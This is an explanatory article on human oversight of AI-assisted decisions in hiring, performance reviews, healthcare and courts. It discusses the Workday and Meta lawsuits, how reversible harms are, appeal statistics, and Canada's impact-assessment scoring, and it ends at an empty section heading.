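# Human review of AI-assisted decisions in hiring, performance evaluation, medicine and law: reversibility, stakes and the limits on autonomous use

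## What AI systems do in these decisions and where people take part

In human review of AI-assisted decisions, a person examines an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. The output may be a score for a job applicant, a rating of an employee, a proposed treatment or a draft legal finding. Organisations adopt human review mainly to catch errors, and how well it does this depends a great deal on the stage at which the review takes place. For example, a recruiter who reads every application with a score beside it does a different job from one who sees only the applications that scored well.

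How much an uncaught error matters depends on the decision's stakes and reversibility. Stakes are how much a person gains or loses by the decision. Reversibility is how fully, quickly and easily someone can undo its effects. High-stakes decisions are not always harder to reverse than low-stakes ones. A payroll error that withholds a month's salary has high stakes for an employee with rent due, but the employer can usually repair most of it within days. A rejection for a minor temporary post has low stakes, but it is hard to reverse once another person has taken the post. Most of the difficulty concerns adverse decisions, which refuse, remove or lower something for the person concerned. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and the company that makes it is the provider.

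### One job application in six steps

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for a job as a customer services specialist at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in the discrimination suit Mobley brought in 2023 against Workday, a provider of personnel software. A judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, so the order is not a finding that these events occurred.

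Mobley usually found a posting on a site such as LinkedIn, followed the link to a Workday page within the employer's website, opened an account, and uploaded a résumé or typed in its contents. Many applications also required a Workday-branded assessment or a personality test. The information collected in this first step already affects the later ones. Mobley's résumé showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and he argues that software can infer age and race from such details even when applicants aren't asked about either.

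Scoring comes next. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes Workday's evidence about one of its scoring tools, Candidate Skills Match. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, assesses how far they match, and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the score is pending or the tool cannot produce one. No court has found that this tool or any other scored the Unum application.

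The third step, recommending, turns a score into advice, such as a shortlist. In the fourth, deciding, a person or a program settles whether the applicant advances. In the fifth, carrying out the decision, the applicant's status changes and the email goes out. The last is appeal, which is any way the applicant can get someone to look at the decision again. Mobley, who says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, took his complaint to a federal court.

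A rejection within 55 minutes, in the middle of the night, suggests that no recruiter read the file, and Lin held in 2024 that automation was a plausible inference. The timing does not show which step the software performed. An employer can instruct a platform to reject everyone who lacks a certain licence, and the email would go out just as quickly without AI. Lin contrasted Workday's tools, which take part in the decision as Mobley describes them, with spreadsheets and email. If an employer sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision. Likewise, an email provider that delivers rejections does not help decide whom to reject.

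The line between scoring and recommending is harder to draw. Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone, apparently because its system cannot reject an applicant without some participation by the employer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California did not accept this argument in 2025. Judge Lin reasoned that software can participate in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone, and that an applicant labeled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left open whether any label below "strong" would also count.

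The same steps recur in the other settings, in outline as follows.

| Step | Job application | Performance rating | Treatment recommendation | Court or arbitration decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Résumé, form answers, tests | Sales figures, call logs, customer ratings | History, scans, laboratory results | Pleadings, exhibits, testimony |
| Scoring | Match between résumé and posting | Result against targets or colleagues | Estimated risk of a disease or complication | Relevance of documents, estimated strength of a claim |
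| Recommending | Grade or shortlist | Proposed rating | Proposed drug, test or discharge | Draft findings |
| Deciding | Recruiter advances or rejects | Manager fixes the rating | Clinician and patient choose | Judge or arbitrator rules |
| Carrying out | Invitation or rejection email | Change in pay, promotion or dismissal | Patient receives the treatment or goes without | Payment, detention or loss of a right |
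| Appeal | Request to reconsider, complaint, lawsuit | Grievance procedure | Second opinion, complaint | Higher court; narrow grounds against an arbitral award |

The settings differ most in the last two rows. A litigant can usually appeal to a higher court through a fixed procedure, whereas a rejected applicant may have no way to appeal within the company. Some treatments can't be undone or remedied once carried out, so a later review can only benefit future patients.

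More than 80% of US employers use AI recruiting or screening tools in some capacity, according to court filings cited by Reuters and reported in Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), which relies on the Reuters account. HireVue, which sells such tools, says seven in ten companies use AI in personnel work and recruitment, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Neither figure measures clinical use in hospitals or legal use in law firms.

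A count of users also does not show which of the six steps they have handed over to AI. In November 2026 Workday told the court that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also says that most of its customers have never used the skills-matching feature, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Both claims come from the defendant, but they are a reason not to assume that an employer using AI in hiring lets it reject people.

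### Five roles for the person

A person or software can carry out any of the six steps, and an AI agent can carry out several in a row. Here, an AI agent means an AI system that carries out several steps and acts through software tools rather than only giving advice. The field has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which focuses on language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. The paper also cites research in which users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, so the confusion also affects how people use agents.

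Product names are also a poor guide to what a system does. ITPro's *‘This technology is going to save the recruiters so much time’* describes two Workday products used by Anew Health, an American organisation that hires about 100 people a month. Recruiting Agent scores résumés against the job requirements. Once a recruiter has picked candidates, Candidate Experience Agent texts and emails them to arrange interviews. The second product fits the definition of "agent" above better than the first.

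*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and autonomy is the extent to which the agent is designed to operate without that user's involvement. In a hiring system, the user is therefore the recruiter, not the applicant. The definition also allows the user to be another AI system, so an action can have its user's approval without any person having seen it. The paper's running example is a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI, so applying the roles to decisions about people takes some interpretation.

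An operator is in charge throughout. The agent helps on request, and if it suggests an action unprompted, it waits for approval before acting. A recruiter in this role might ask the agent to summarize a long résumé, but would personally do the scoring, make the recommendations and decide. Feng and colleagues consider this level well suited to high-stakes work that requires a lot of expertise, where a lack of user involvement can cause accountability problems.

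As collaborators, the user and the agent divide the work. Both can plan and execute, and the user can edit the agent's output or take over at any time. In hiring, the recruiter and the agent share the first three of the six steps, but the recruiter still makes the decision. For example, the agent might collect references and score half the files while the recruiter scores the rest and corrects grades that look wrong.

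A user acting as a consultant has less control. The agent plans and works for longer stretches, asking the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to edit the output directly or take control. In hiring, the agent would collect and score applications and draw up the shortlist, while the recruiter would comment on the criteria and the draft. The recruiter would thus influence the scoring and recommendations indirectly. Much depends on whether the agent consults the recruiter at the right moments, a problem that Feng and colleagues leave open.

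The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue alone, because it has failed at something, needs a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. The agent does the first three steps and most of the fourth, since it has already selected an option and seeks only confirmation. An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must stop until a person approves the next action. Here, the natural place for a gate is between deciding and carrying out, before the agent sends the rejection. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions, where mistakes carry no significant risk. Whether screening fits that description depends on whose risk is counted, because losing one good applicant among hundreds does the employer little harm but may harm the applicant a great deal.

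The paper already shows two weaknesses in the approver's role. Users who lose interest may approve actions without looking, which is similar to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence that should have led to its rejection. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential, which may be difficult. If it treats a change of status from "active" to "closed" as routine, it will not ask the user to approve the change.

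An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, which stops further emails but does not recall those already sent. The agent does all the collecting, scoring, recommending, deciding and carrying out, so people can review a particular rejection only afterwards, in effect on appeal.

A system's capability does not determine any of these roles. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. Deployers can therefore keep software from rejecting people on its own either by withholding the tool that sends rejections or by requiring a person's approval before the tool is used. Withholding the tool is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone's attention. The legal question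 of human involvement is whether a person at any of these points did enough for the decision not to count as automated.

### How a ranking can settle the outcome

Software that never goes beyond scoring can still determine who gets an interview. An applicant's chance of an interview is the chance that somebody reads the application, multiplied by the chance of an interview once somebody has read it:

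P(interview) = P(read) × P(interview | read)

The recruiter's judgement affects only the second factor. Suppose 500 people apply and the recruiter has time to read 50 applications. If the recruiter starts at the top of the ranking, the other 450 go unread because of their position in the list, although no program has rejected anyone and a person made every recorded choice. Nobody may have chosen the cut-off in advance, since it can simply be the point at which the recruiter ran out of time.

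Anew Health comes close to this pattern. ITPro reports that its software grades candidates from A to D and that recruiters concentrate on A and B, though they can open the C and D files. How closely it fits the pattern depends on how often they do. The software also adapts to recruiters' feedback and to which candidates they move forward. Recruiters who interview a weak A candidate therefore correct the software, but they can't correct a D given to a strong candidate whose file they never open.

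Workable (2026), another provider, reports that its agent evaluated 1.2 million applications after its launch in May 2026 and picked out more than 350,000 candidates for contact. Nearly 200,000 of them went on to talk to a recruiter or hiring manager. Roughly seven in ten applications therefore did not lead to contact by the agent, and the company's count does not show whether a recruiter looked at any of those. Workable emphasizes that only 222 candidates asked for a human when the agent offered one, but the software had already selected the candidates who received that offer.

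In response, a Workday spokesperson told ITPro that the company's tools make no hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. In its November filings, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, the company adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that had enabled the disputed features and from those that had not. This is a fair point against reading too much into silence, since recruiters left applications unread long before software ranked them. But similar outcomes for a group of plaintiffs do not show that the same applicants would have missed out under both methods, because a ranking changes which applications go unread even where the number stays the same.

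Automated scoring may also change how often the same person's applications go unread. Two recruiters skimming applications at different companies will tend to overlook different people, while two companies using the same scoring tool may overlook the same ones. In 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave weight to this possibility when it treated Workday as the common denominator in more than 100 rejections across many industries. Workday disputes the premise, saying that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. The court is due to hear argument on 9 March 2027 on whether the applicants can sue as a group.

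## Why a wrong decision is hard to undo

If the applicants suing Workday win, the court can award them money, but employers will have filled most of the jobs long before. Undoing a harm means putting the person back where they would have been without the error, while compensating them means giving them something else, usually money, that a court or company treats as equal in value. An employer that repairs a payroll error does both, because the employee lost money and gets money back. In most other decisions about people, compensation is not the same as undoing the harm, and much of the harm may remain even when the error is recorded as fully corrected.

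### Harm to the body and lost time

Bodily harm is the clearest example of a result that is hard to undo. Suppose software that sorts brain scans by urgency puts a stroke patient near the bottom of the list. Doctors generally give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms, so even if a radiologist reads the scan correctly the next morning, it is probably too late to use them. *Time Is Brain—Quantified* (Saver, 2006) estimates that a typical large stroke destroys 1.9 million neurons each minute it goes untreated. Other medical errors may do no lasting harm, such as a wrongly prescribed drug that a doctor stops after a day.

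Other losses are permanent because the benefit was needed at a particular time. An employer that wrongly refuses parental leave can grant the same number of days two years later, but by then the newborn is a toddler. Time wrongly spent in custody also cannot be returned, even if the person is later compensated. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to footage of a shoplifter, and they held him for about 30 hours. The city agreed in 2024 to pay him $300,000.

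In medicine, whether a wrong decision can be undone may depend on the patient's savings. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for rehabilitation after a hip operation, then changes its mind six months later. A patient who paid for the rehabilitation herself gets her money back, which repairs most of the harm. A patient who could not afford it went without during the weeks when it would have helped most. The insurer made the same error in both cases, so knowing the type of decision is not enough to tell how reversible it is.

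### Deadlines and finality

Legal deadlines make some errors permanent even when a remedy would still be possible. A US job applicant usually has 180 days to file a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The period generally starts when the applicant learns of the rejection, so an applicant who discovers two years later that software ranked her last will usually be too late, although courts sometimes allow extra time.

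Courts can apply appeal deadlines strictly. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a judge had mistakenly given a prisoner 17 days to appeal when the statute allowed 14. The prisoner met the judge's deadline but missed the statutory one, and the US Supreme Court held that the appeal came too late. Arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, is even more final. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set an award aside for reasons such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not for an ordinary mistake about the facts.

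A good argument for finality is that other people rely on decisions. Giving a rejected applicant the job a year later may mean removing somebody who did nothing wrong, and American courts seldom order that. The argument is weaker when reversing the decision would displace nobody, as with a refused insurance claim. It also depends on the person having had a fair chance to object in time, which requires knowing that something went wrong.

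### Errors nobody sees

If an employer hires ten of 500 applicants and eight do well, the 80% success rate covers only the people hired. Nobody learns how the other 490 would have performed, and the employer's records would look the same whether five of them would have done the job well or a hundred. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this situation, in which outcomes exist only for the people whom an earlier decision let through. The paper illustrates it with bail, where a court can observe whether a released defendant returns for trial but not whether a jailed defendant would have done so.

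A bad hire becomes visible within months and gives the employer a reason to tighten its criteria. The employer doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have performed, so turning away a good one gives it no reason to loosen them. Software that learns from past hires lacks the same information.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution that uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. They start with the people released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes are known. They then have the software remove the people it rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the two failure rates. This works only if the judges receive similar cases, as they do when a court assigns cases at random. It still gives no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, and an employer that uses one cut-off for everyone has no leniently selected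 group to start from.

An employer can also sample the rejected files. If a recruiter reads 20 files drawn at random from 450 unread ones and finds three that deserved an interview, the best estimate is that 15% of the 450, or about 68 people, deserved one. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Reading the files also shows only who deserved an interview, so to learn who would have done the job well, the employer has to hire some people the software ranked low.

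Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used a large company's records to build a screening algorithm that gave extra weight to applicants about whom the company had little past data. They estimated that it would have picked stronger candidates than the recruiters did, and more Black and Hispanic candidates. An algorithm trained only to repeat past successes also did better than the recruiters on quality but picked fewer Black and Hispanic candidates. Because these estimates rely on past records, they have a version of the same missing-outcome problem, but they suggest that looking beyond familiar applicants needn't lower the quality of the candidates an employer picks.

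### The same rejection at many employers

The usual remedy for a wrong rejection is to apply elsewhere, which works less well if employers share a model. Suppose ten employers each reject 70% of applicants, a share written here as r. The chance that all k employers reject the same person is

P(all reject) = r^k if their decisions are independent

P(all reject) = r if they use the same score and the same cut-off.

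If ten employers each reject 70% of applicants, all ten reject the same applicant 2.8% of the time when their decisions are independent and 70% of the time when their decisions are identical. The average applicant gets seven rejections either way, so no single employer would notice a difference. Real employers fall between these two cases, because human recruiters also share preferences and employers with the same software can set different cut-offs.

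Researchers use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean the sharing of one model, and "outcome homogenisation" to mean the tendency for the same people to be rejected everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show mathematically that monoculture can hurt employers too. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each chooses between a shared algorithm and its own less accurate evaluators. The algorithm may be the better choice for each firm, yet the two together can end up with worse hires because the second firm no longer evaluates candidates independently. The result does not show how often this happens.

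*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures homogenisation by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In the ten-employer example this ratio is about 25. In the paper's experiments, systems built with the same training data consistently showed more homogenisation, while results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems that classify images, speech and text. It found more cases that every system got wrong than chance would predict, and improvements in one system seldom helped with those cases. Neither paper measures hiring directly, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for its size in the labour market.

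The Workday litigation may provide some of the missing evidence. If employers configure the tools as differently as Workday says, identical rejections are less likely than one would expect from the number of employers using the tools. But the applicants can't easily check how each employer set up its tools.

### Ratings that feed later decisions

A mistaken performance rating can do most of its damage years after the review. If it costs an employee earning $100,000 a $2,000 raise, and later annual raises are 3% of salary, the gap in pay grows each year and she loses about $23,000 over ten years. Correcting the rating in the third year doesn't stop the loss unless someone also recalculates her pay. A missed promotion is harder to reverse, because a colleague may hold the post she would have had.

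Ratings also follow people to other employers. In April 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on the dismissal of thousands of probationary federal workers through template letters that cited performance. He called that reason a sham and said the false label was an injury that would last their whole working lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Performance-Based Federal Worker Layoffs a 'Sham' Judge Rules* (2025). He required the agencies to clarify that the dismissals were not based on performance. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that correcting a label and restoring a job are separate remedies. The clarification helps only with future employers who see it.

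### The suit by 26 Meta employees

In May 2026 Meta told nearly 8,000 employees, about a tenth of its workforce, that they were losing their jobs. Twenty-six of them sued on 13 July. *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims* (Starr, 2026) identifies the case as Does 1-26 v. Meta Platforms Inc. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* reports that all 26 had taken protected leave, for which employers cannot legally penalise them, and had requested or received a disability accommodation.

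The plaintiffs allege that Meta scored and ranked employees with several AI-assisted systems. The Business Times' *US judge won't block Meta from laying off workers* (2026), a Reuters report, lists an assistant called Metamate, a "second brain" that tracked an employee's communications and documents, and a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. The plaintiffs mainly allege that employees cannot accumulate many of these scores while on leave. If a score adds up a year's output, an employee who takes four months' leave but otherwise works at the same pace as her colleagues will get two-thirds of their score. Dividing by the months worked would remove the gap, but the plaintiffs say that Meta did not account for leave.

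Some individual accounts concern ratings rather than the final selection for layoffs. In Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs*, an engineer says his ratings fell after he took leave to recover from an injury. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta accused of using AI to pick employees with medical conditions* reports similar claims from workers on medical leave. It also describes a manager with high reviews who gave notice of maternity leave in April and learned weeks later that she was losing her job. Her high reviews give no sign that a score had counted earlier absences against her, so the problem in her case may lie in the final selection.

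Meta denies the allegations and says that people, not AI, made the decisions. IBTimes UK's *How Meta Chose Workers for Layoffs* summarises the company's fullest account, a sworn declaration by Linh Doan, a personnel director. According to Doan, business leaders first chose which parts of the organisation to cut, then grouped employees by level and role. They fixed the selection criteria before assessing anyone, and managers could not depart from them afterwards. Doan also says that the activity-monitoring tool launched on 22 April, when selection was already under way. If so, its data could hardly have shaped the earliest decisions, which seriously weakens that part of the complaint.

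The declaration also confirms that past performance ratings were among the criteria. One plaintiff had received "Consistently Met Expectations", the lowest rating that still counts as meeting expectations, and lost the job because Meta preferred to keep people with stronger records. According to Doan, managers did not know who had taken leave. That counts against deliberate discrimination, but if leave had already lowered someone's rating, a manager unaware of the leave would have had no reason to correct for it.

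So the dispute is about how the ratings were produced. IBTimes UK notes that the declaration does not address whether employees' use of AI tools influenced their ratings. Meta has denied elsewhere that it based performance reviews on AI use, according to Inside Retail's *What hurdles do workers face in AI layoff lawsuits?*, another Reuters report. The plaintiffs had no evidence to challenge this. Judge William Orrick observed that they "were not in the rooms where it happened" and said that without a rebuttal he had to accept Meta's account. His acceptance therefore reflects who held the evidence and does not establish that the ratings were free of the alleged error.

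### Why the court did not halt the layoffs

The plaintiffs had agreed to take employment disputes to individual arbitration, but their agreements allowed temporary court orders. They asked Orrick to preserve their jobs and benefits until the arbitrators decided. They sought a temporary restraining order, which is a short emergency measure, and a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer. Both generally require the applicant to show likely irreparable harm and a strong enough case on the merits. The court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

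Irreparable harm here means harm that a later award cannot adequately compensate. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the leading case on lost jobs, a federal agency wanted to dismiss Jeanne Murray, a probationary employee, and a lower court told it to keep her on while she pursued an administrative appeal. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a temporary loss of income is not usually irreparable if the employee can recover the money later. It allowed for exceptions in extraordinary cases, but said that a lack of savings or difficulty finding another job would not normally be enough, since most dismissed employees face those problems.

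The rule is practical, because without it a court could have to suspend almost any dismissal while the parties argued about it. But it understates the harm that delay does to many people. An employee may lose her home before she receives back pay with interest, yet in law the employer has still compensated her for the lost income. For assessing risk, the EU's AI Act instead presumes that outcomes which damage health, safety or fundamental rights are not easily reversible.

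The lawyers in the Meta case disagreed about whether the workers' losses could be undone. Barbara Cowan told Orrick that there was "no do-over for bonding with a new baby", according to The Business Times. Erin Connell, for Meta, replied that the workers were losing the employer's subsidy for their insurance rather than the coverage itself, and could recover such losses if they won in arbitration. Both statements can be true. An arbitrator can award the cost of insurance, but an employee who can't afford the premiums in the meantime may put off treatment.

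On 17 July Orrick refused the restraining order. According to *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" about the merits, but he found that four of the five harms they claimed were compensable. The last column below goes beyond the order and lists what a later award would probably not repair.

| Claimed harm | Orrick's view in July | What money would leave unrepaired |
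|---|---|---|
| Employer-sponsored health insurance | Compensable | Treatment that the employee delayed or went without |
| Protected leave | Compensable | Time with a newborn, or time to recover |
| Unvested shares | Compensable | Little apart from the delay |
| The ability to undo the layoffs once final | Compensable | The old post, if Meta has reorganised the team |
| Work visa and immigration status | Likely irreparable | The right to remain in the country |

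Four plaintiffs held visas that Meta sponsored. After losing their jobs, they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the United States. Orrick wrote that this loss was "different" and might justify an injunction, but he did not stop the four terminations. He ordered Meta to explain under oath how and why it had selected these employees. The deadline was 23 July, according to Outlook Business, a day after many of the layoffs were due to become final. The order gave the four only information, though Outlook Business calls it partial relief. IBTimes UK points out that Meta's declaration did not discuss their immigration deadline.

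Meta opposed the longer injunction on 10 August. *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (MLex, 2026) reports its argument that the plaintiffs could get all the relief they wanted in the arbitrations they had already begun. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Judge Orrick said at the 24 August hearing, though not in a written ruling, that the plaintiffs were unlikely to win the injunction. He did not think the record showed that they would probably succeed on the merits, and he thought arbitration was the better place for their claims, including their request for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. For anyone whose job ended on 22 July, the hearing fell on the 33rd day of a grace period of at most 60 days.

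Courts can reverse layoffs when the legal ground is clear. In December 2025, Judge Susan Illston ordered the US government to restore at least 500 employees because their dismissals broke a specific statute, although she delayed reinstatement by five days (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Shutdown Layoffs Paused Again by California Judge*, 2025). The Meta plaintiffs had no statute that forbade the layoffs outright, so they had to prove what had happened inside the selection process. Arbitration may get them that evidence, but it is confidential. Christine Webber, a plaintiffs' lawyer quoted by Inside Retail, points out that an employee who proves that a system discriminates has no way to tell colleagues. The next employee with the same complaint therefore has to start again.

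### How far appeals correct errors

Data on appeals are better for Medicare Advantage than for hiring. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to cover people who are over 65 or disabled. Many treatments need the plan's approval in advance, known as prior authorisation. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that the plans refused 3.2 million requests in whole or part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was used.

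We can't infer from these reversals that about 80% of refusals were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Doctors are more likely to help with a strong case, and a patient may give up on a weak one. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, in which case the first refusal may have been reasonable on the information available. The 90% error rate claimed in the complaint against the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care, has a similar problem because it is also inferred from reversals.

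The appeal figures alone barely constrain the overall error rate. Of every 100 refusals, about 12 led to an appeal and just under 10 to a reversal. The error rate was about 10% if every reversal corrected an error and all the other refusals were right, but about 98% if everyone who did not appeal also had a good case. A higher success rate among the 12 appeals would hardly narrow this range, because the other 88 refusals would still be unexamined.

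*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the 80% of appealed refusals that were reversed, which suggests that people with good cases are more likely to appeal. If the 13% rate also held in 2023, and every reversal corrected a true error, about 110,000 wrongful refusals would have stood that year because nobody appealed them. This is only a rough estimate, because the two sources cover different years and define an error differently.

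Employers could apply the same method to rejected applicants. Their complaints are an even less reliable guide, because most of them never learn why they were rejected. Few complaints may mean that the decisions were good, or that applicants did not know they had reason to complain.

Even a successful appeal may come too late. A Medicare Advantage plan generally has up to 30 days to decide a standard appeal over treatment the patient has not yet had, and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. An appeal won on the thirtieth day counts as a success in the figures, even if the treatment would have worked much better in the first week.

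## How stakes and reversibility are scored

An appeal may come too late to help, so before an organisation starts using a system, it has to decide how closely people should check the results. Canada's federal government bases that choice on a score from a questionnaire, which departments complete for each system that makes or supports administrative decisions (those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests). The score determines, among other things, whether a person must make the final decision.

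### Points and levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets management rules for the rest of the federal government. Its guide *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, describes a questionnaire that scores risk with 65 questions worth up to 169 points in total.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
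| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

A department divides its points by 169 to find the system's level. A score of up to 25% means Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% means Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% means Level III (high), and above 75% means Level IV (very high).

Another 41 questions are about mitigation, the measures a department takes to control the risks. They cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, such as whether people can challenge a decision. The answers are scored separately, out of 77 points. A department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of these points, which means 62 or more.

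Suppose a system that assesses applications for a disability benefit scores 95 risk points. Its level depends on whether the department qualifies for the deduction:

Without the deduction: 95 ÷ 169 = 56%, which is Level III

With the deduction: 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 ÷ 169 = 48%, which is Level II

The deduction has this effect on any system that scores between roughly 85 and 99 points. It also moves systems with roughly 127 to 149 points from Level IV to Level III, and systems just above the Level I limit down to Level I. For all other systems, it lowers the score without changing what the department has to do. For example, Public Services and Procurement Canada reported a raw score of 54 and a final score of 46 for a Level II system, which matches a 15% deduction.

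### What each level requires

A separate directive sets the duties for each level. Canada amended it on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The table below follows the consultation draft for that amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the final wording may differ in detail. As in the 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the main distinction in the draft is that a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

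| | Levels I and II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A person must make the final decision |
| What people do | Take part in quality assurance; can override decisions | Review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness; have a clearly defined part in the process; can override decisions |

If the disability benefit system drops to Level II, the department may let it refuse applications without a person deciding each one. Staff would check its overall quality and could override a decision, but only if they noticed a problem. Under the draft, an assistant deputy minister, the senior official responsible for the programme, could approve the system. Level III would require approval from the deputy head, who runs the department. Staff would also no longer need recurring training that covers the system's technical side.

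At both levels, the draft requires at least one qualified expert to review the system. It also requires that anyone refused a benefit receive an explanation of the main factors in the decision and of how officers used the system's output. The explanation requirements differ between refusals and approvals, but the rules on who decides are the same.

The chance of a lower level gives departments a reason to test their data for bias and keep an audit trail, which should help them make fewer errors and find more of them. But departments earn mitigation points for very different measures. On an older version of the questionnaire, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show two points for letting staff override the system and one for removing identifying details from personal data. Of these two measures, only the override can undo a wrong refusal. And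 if the current version still gives credit for overrides, allowing staff to intervene can help a department qualify for a deduction that removes the requirement for a human to make the decision.

### How little reversibility can change the level

Reversibility accounts for a small share of the points. The older form has one question about whether the effects are reversible and another about how long they last, and the answer "Reversible" earns one point. If "irreversible" earned four, one point for each level, that would be 2.4% of the current 169 points. Even ten points would be 6%, while each level spans about 25%. A permanent effect can therefore raise the level only when the system is close to the next cut-off.

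The same is true, to a lesser degree, of impact as a whole. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. It would need about 33 points from other areas to reach Level III. A system with no impact points could score 69%, well inside Level III, because of its data, design and other features. Neither case is realistic, since any decision about a person uses some data and has some effect, but they show that a department can't infer moderate harm from a Level II result.

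One defence of this weighting is that poor data and opaque algorithms make errors more likely, and a small chance of serious harm may matter less than a large chance of moderate harm. But adding the points together is a crude way to combine these things. The loss that remains after a correction is closer to a product:

unrepaired loss = original loss × share that nobody can undo

A person who loses $10,000 and gets nine-tenths of it back from a department is still out $1,000, and so worse off than someone who loses $100 and gets nothing back. The questionnaire nevertheless gives the $100 loss more points for irreversibility. The stakes questions may make up the difference, but a given degree of irreversibility adds the same number of points whether the decision concerns a camping permit or a deportation.

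Departments also have to judge reversibility for themselves. The form by Employment and Social Development Canada concerns Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. New information about past claims leads to about 300,000 recalculations a year. A model predicts whether each one would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the unchanged cases and give officers more time for the others. The department answered that the effects were reversible and brief. It explained that the model would reduce the backlog, a benefit that does not show its errors are reversible. The system scored 30 points and was placed at Level I.

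Employment and Social Development Canada describes the worst case as a claimant who is owed more but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. The department can easily correct this by paying the difference, but only if someone finds the error. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, and they check some of the closed claims at random, but a claimant who doesn't know about an underpayment has no reason to ask. The department also reports that the model identifies claims with no change accurately "at a rate of 90%". If this means that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are unchanged, one in ten of the closed claims is wrong. If it means that the model finds 90% of all unchanged claims, we can't tell from the figure how many closed claims are wrong.

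The department also has to give one answer for all claimants, although back pay repairs less of the harm for people without savings. It could explain this in the form's text box, but only the selected option counts toward the score.

### A change in how the levels are described

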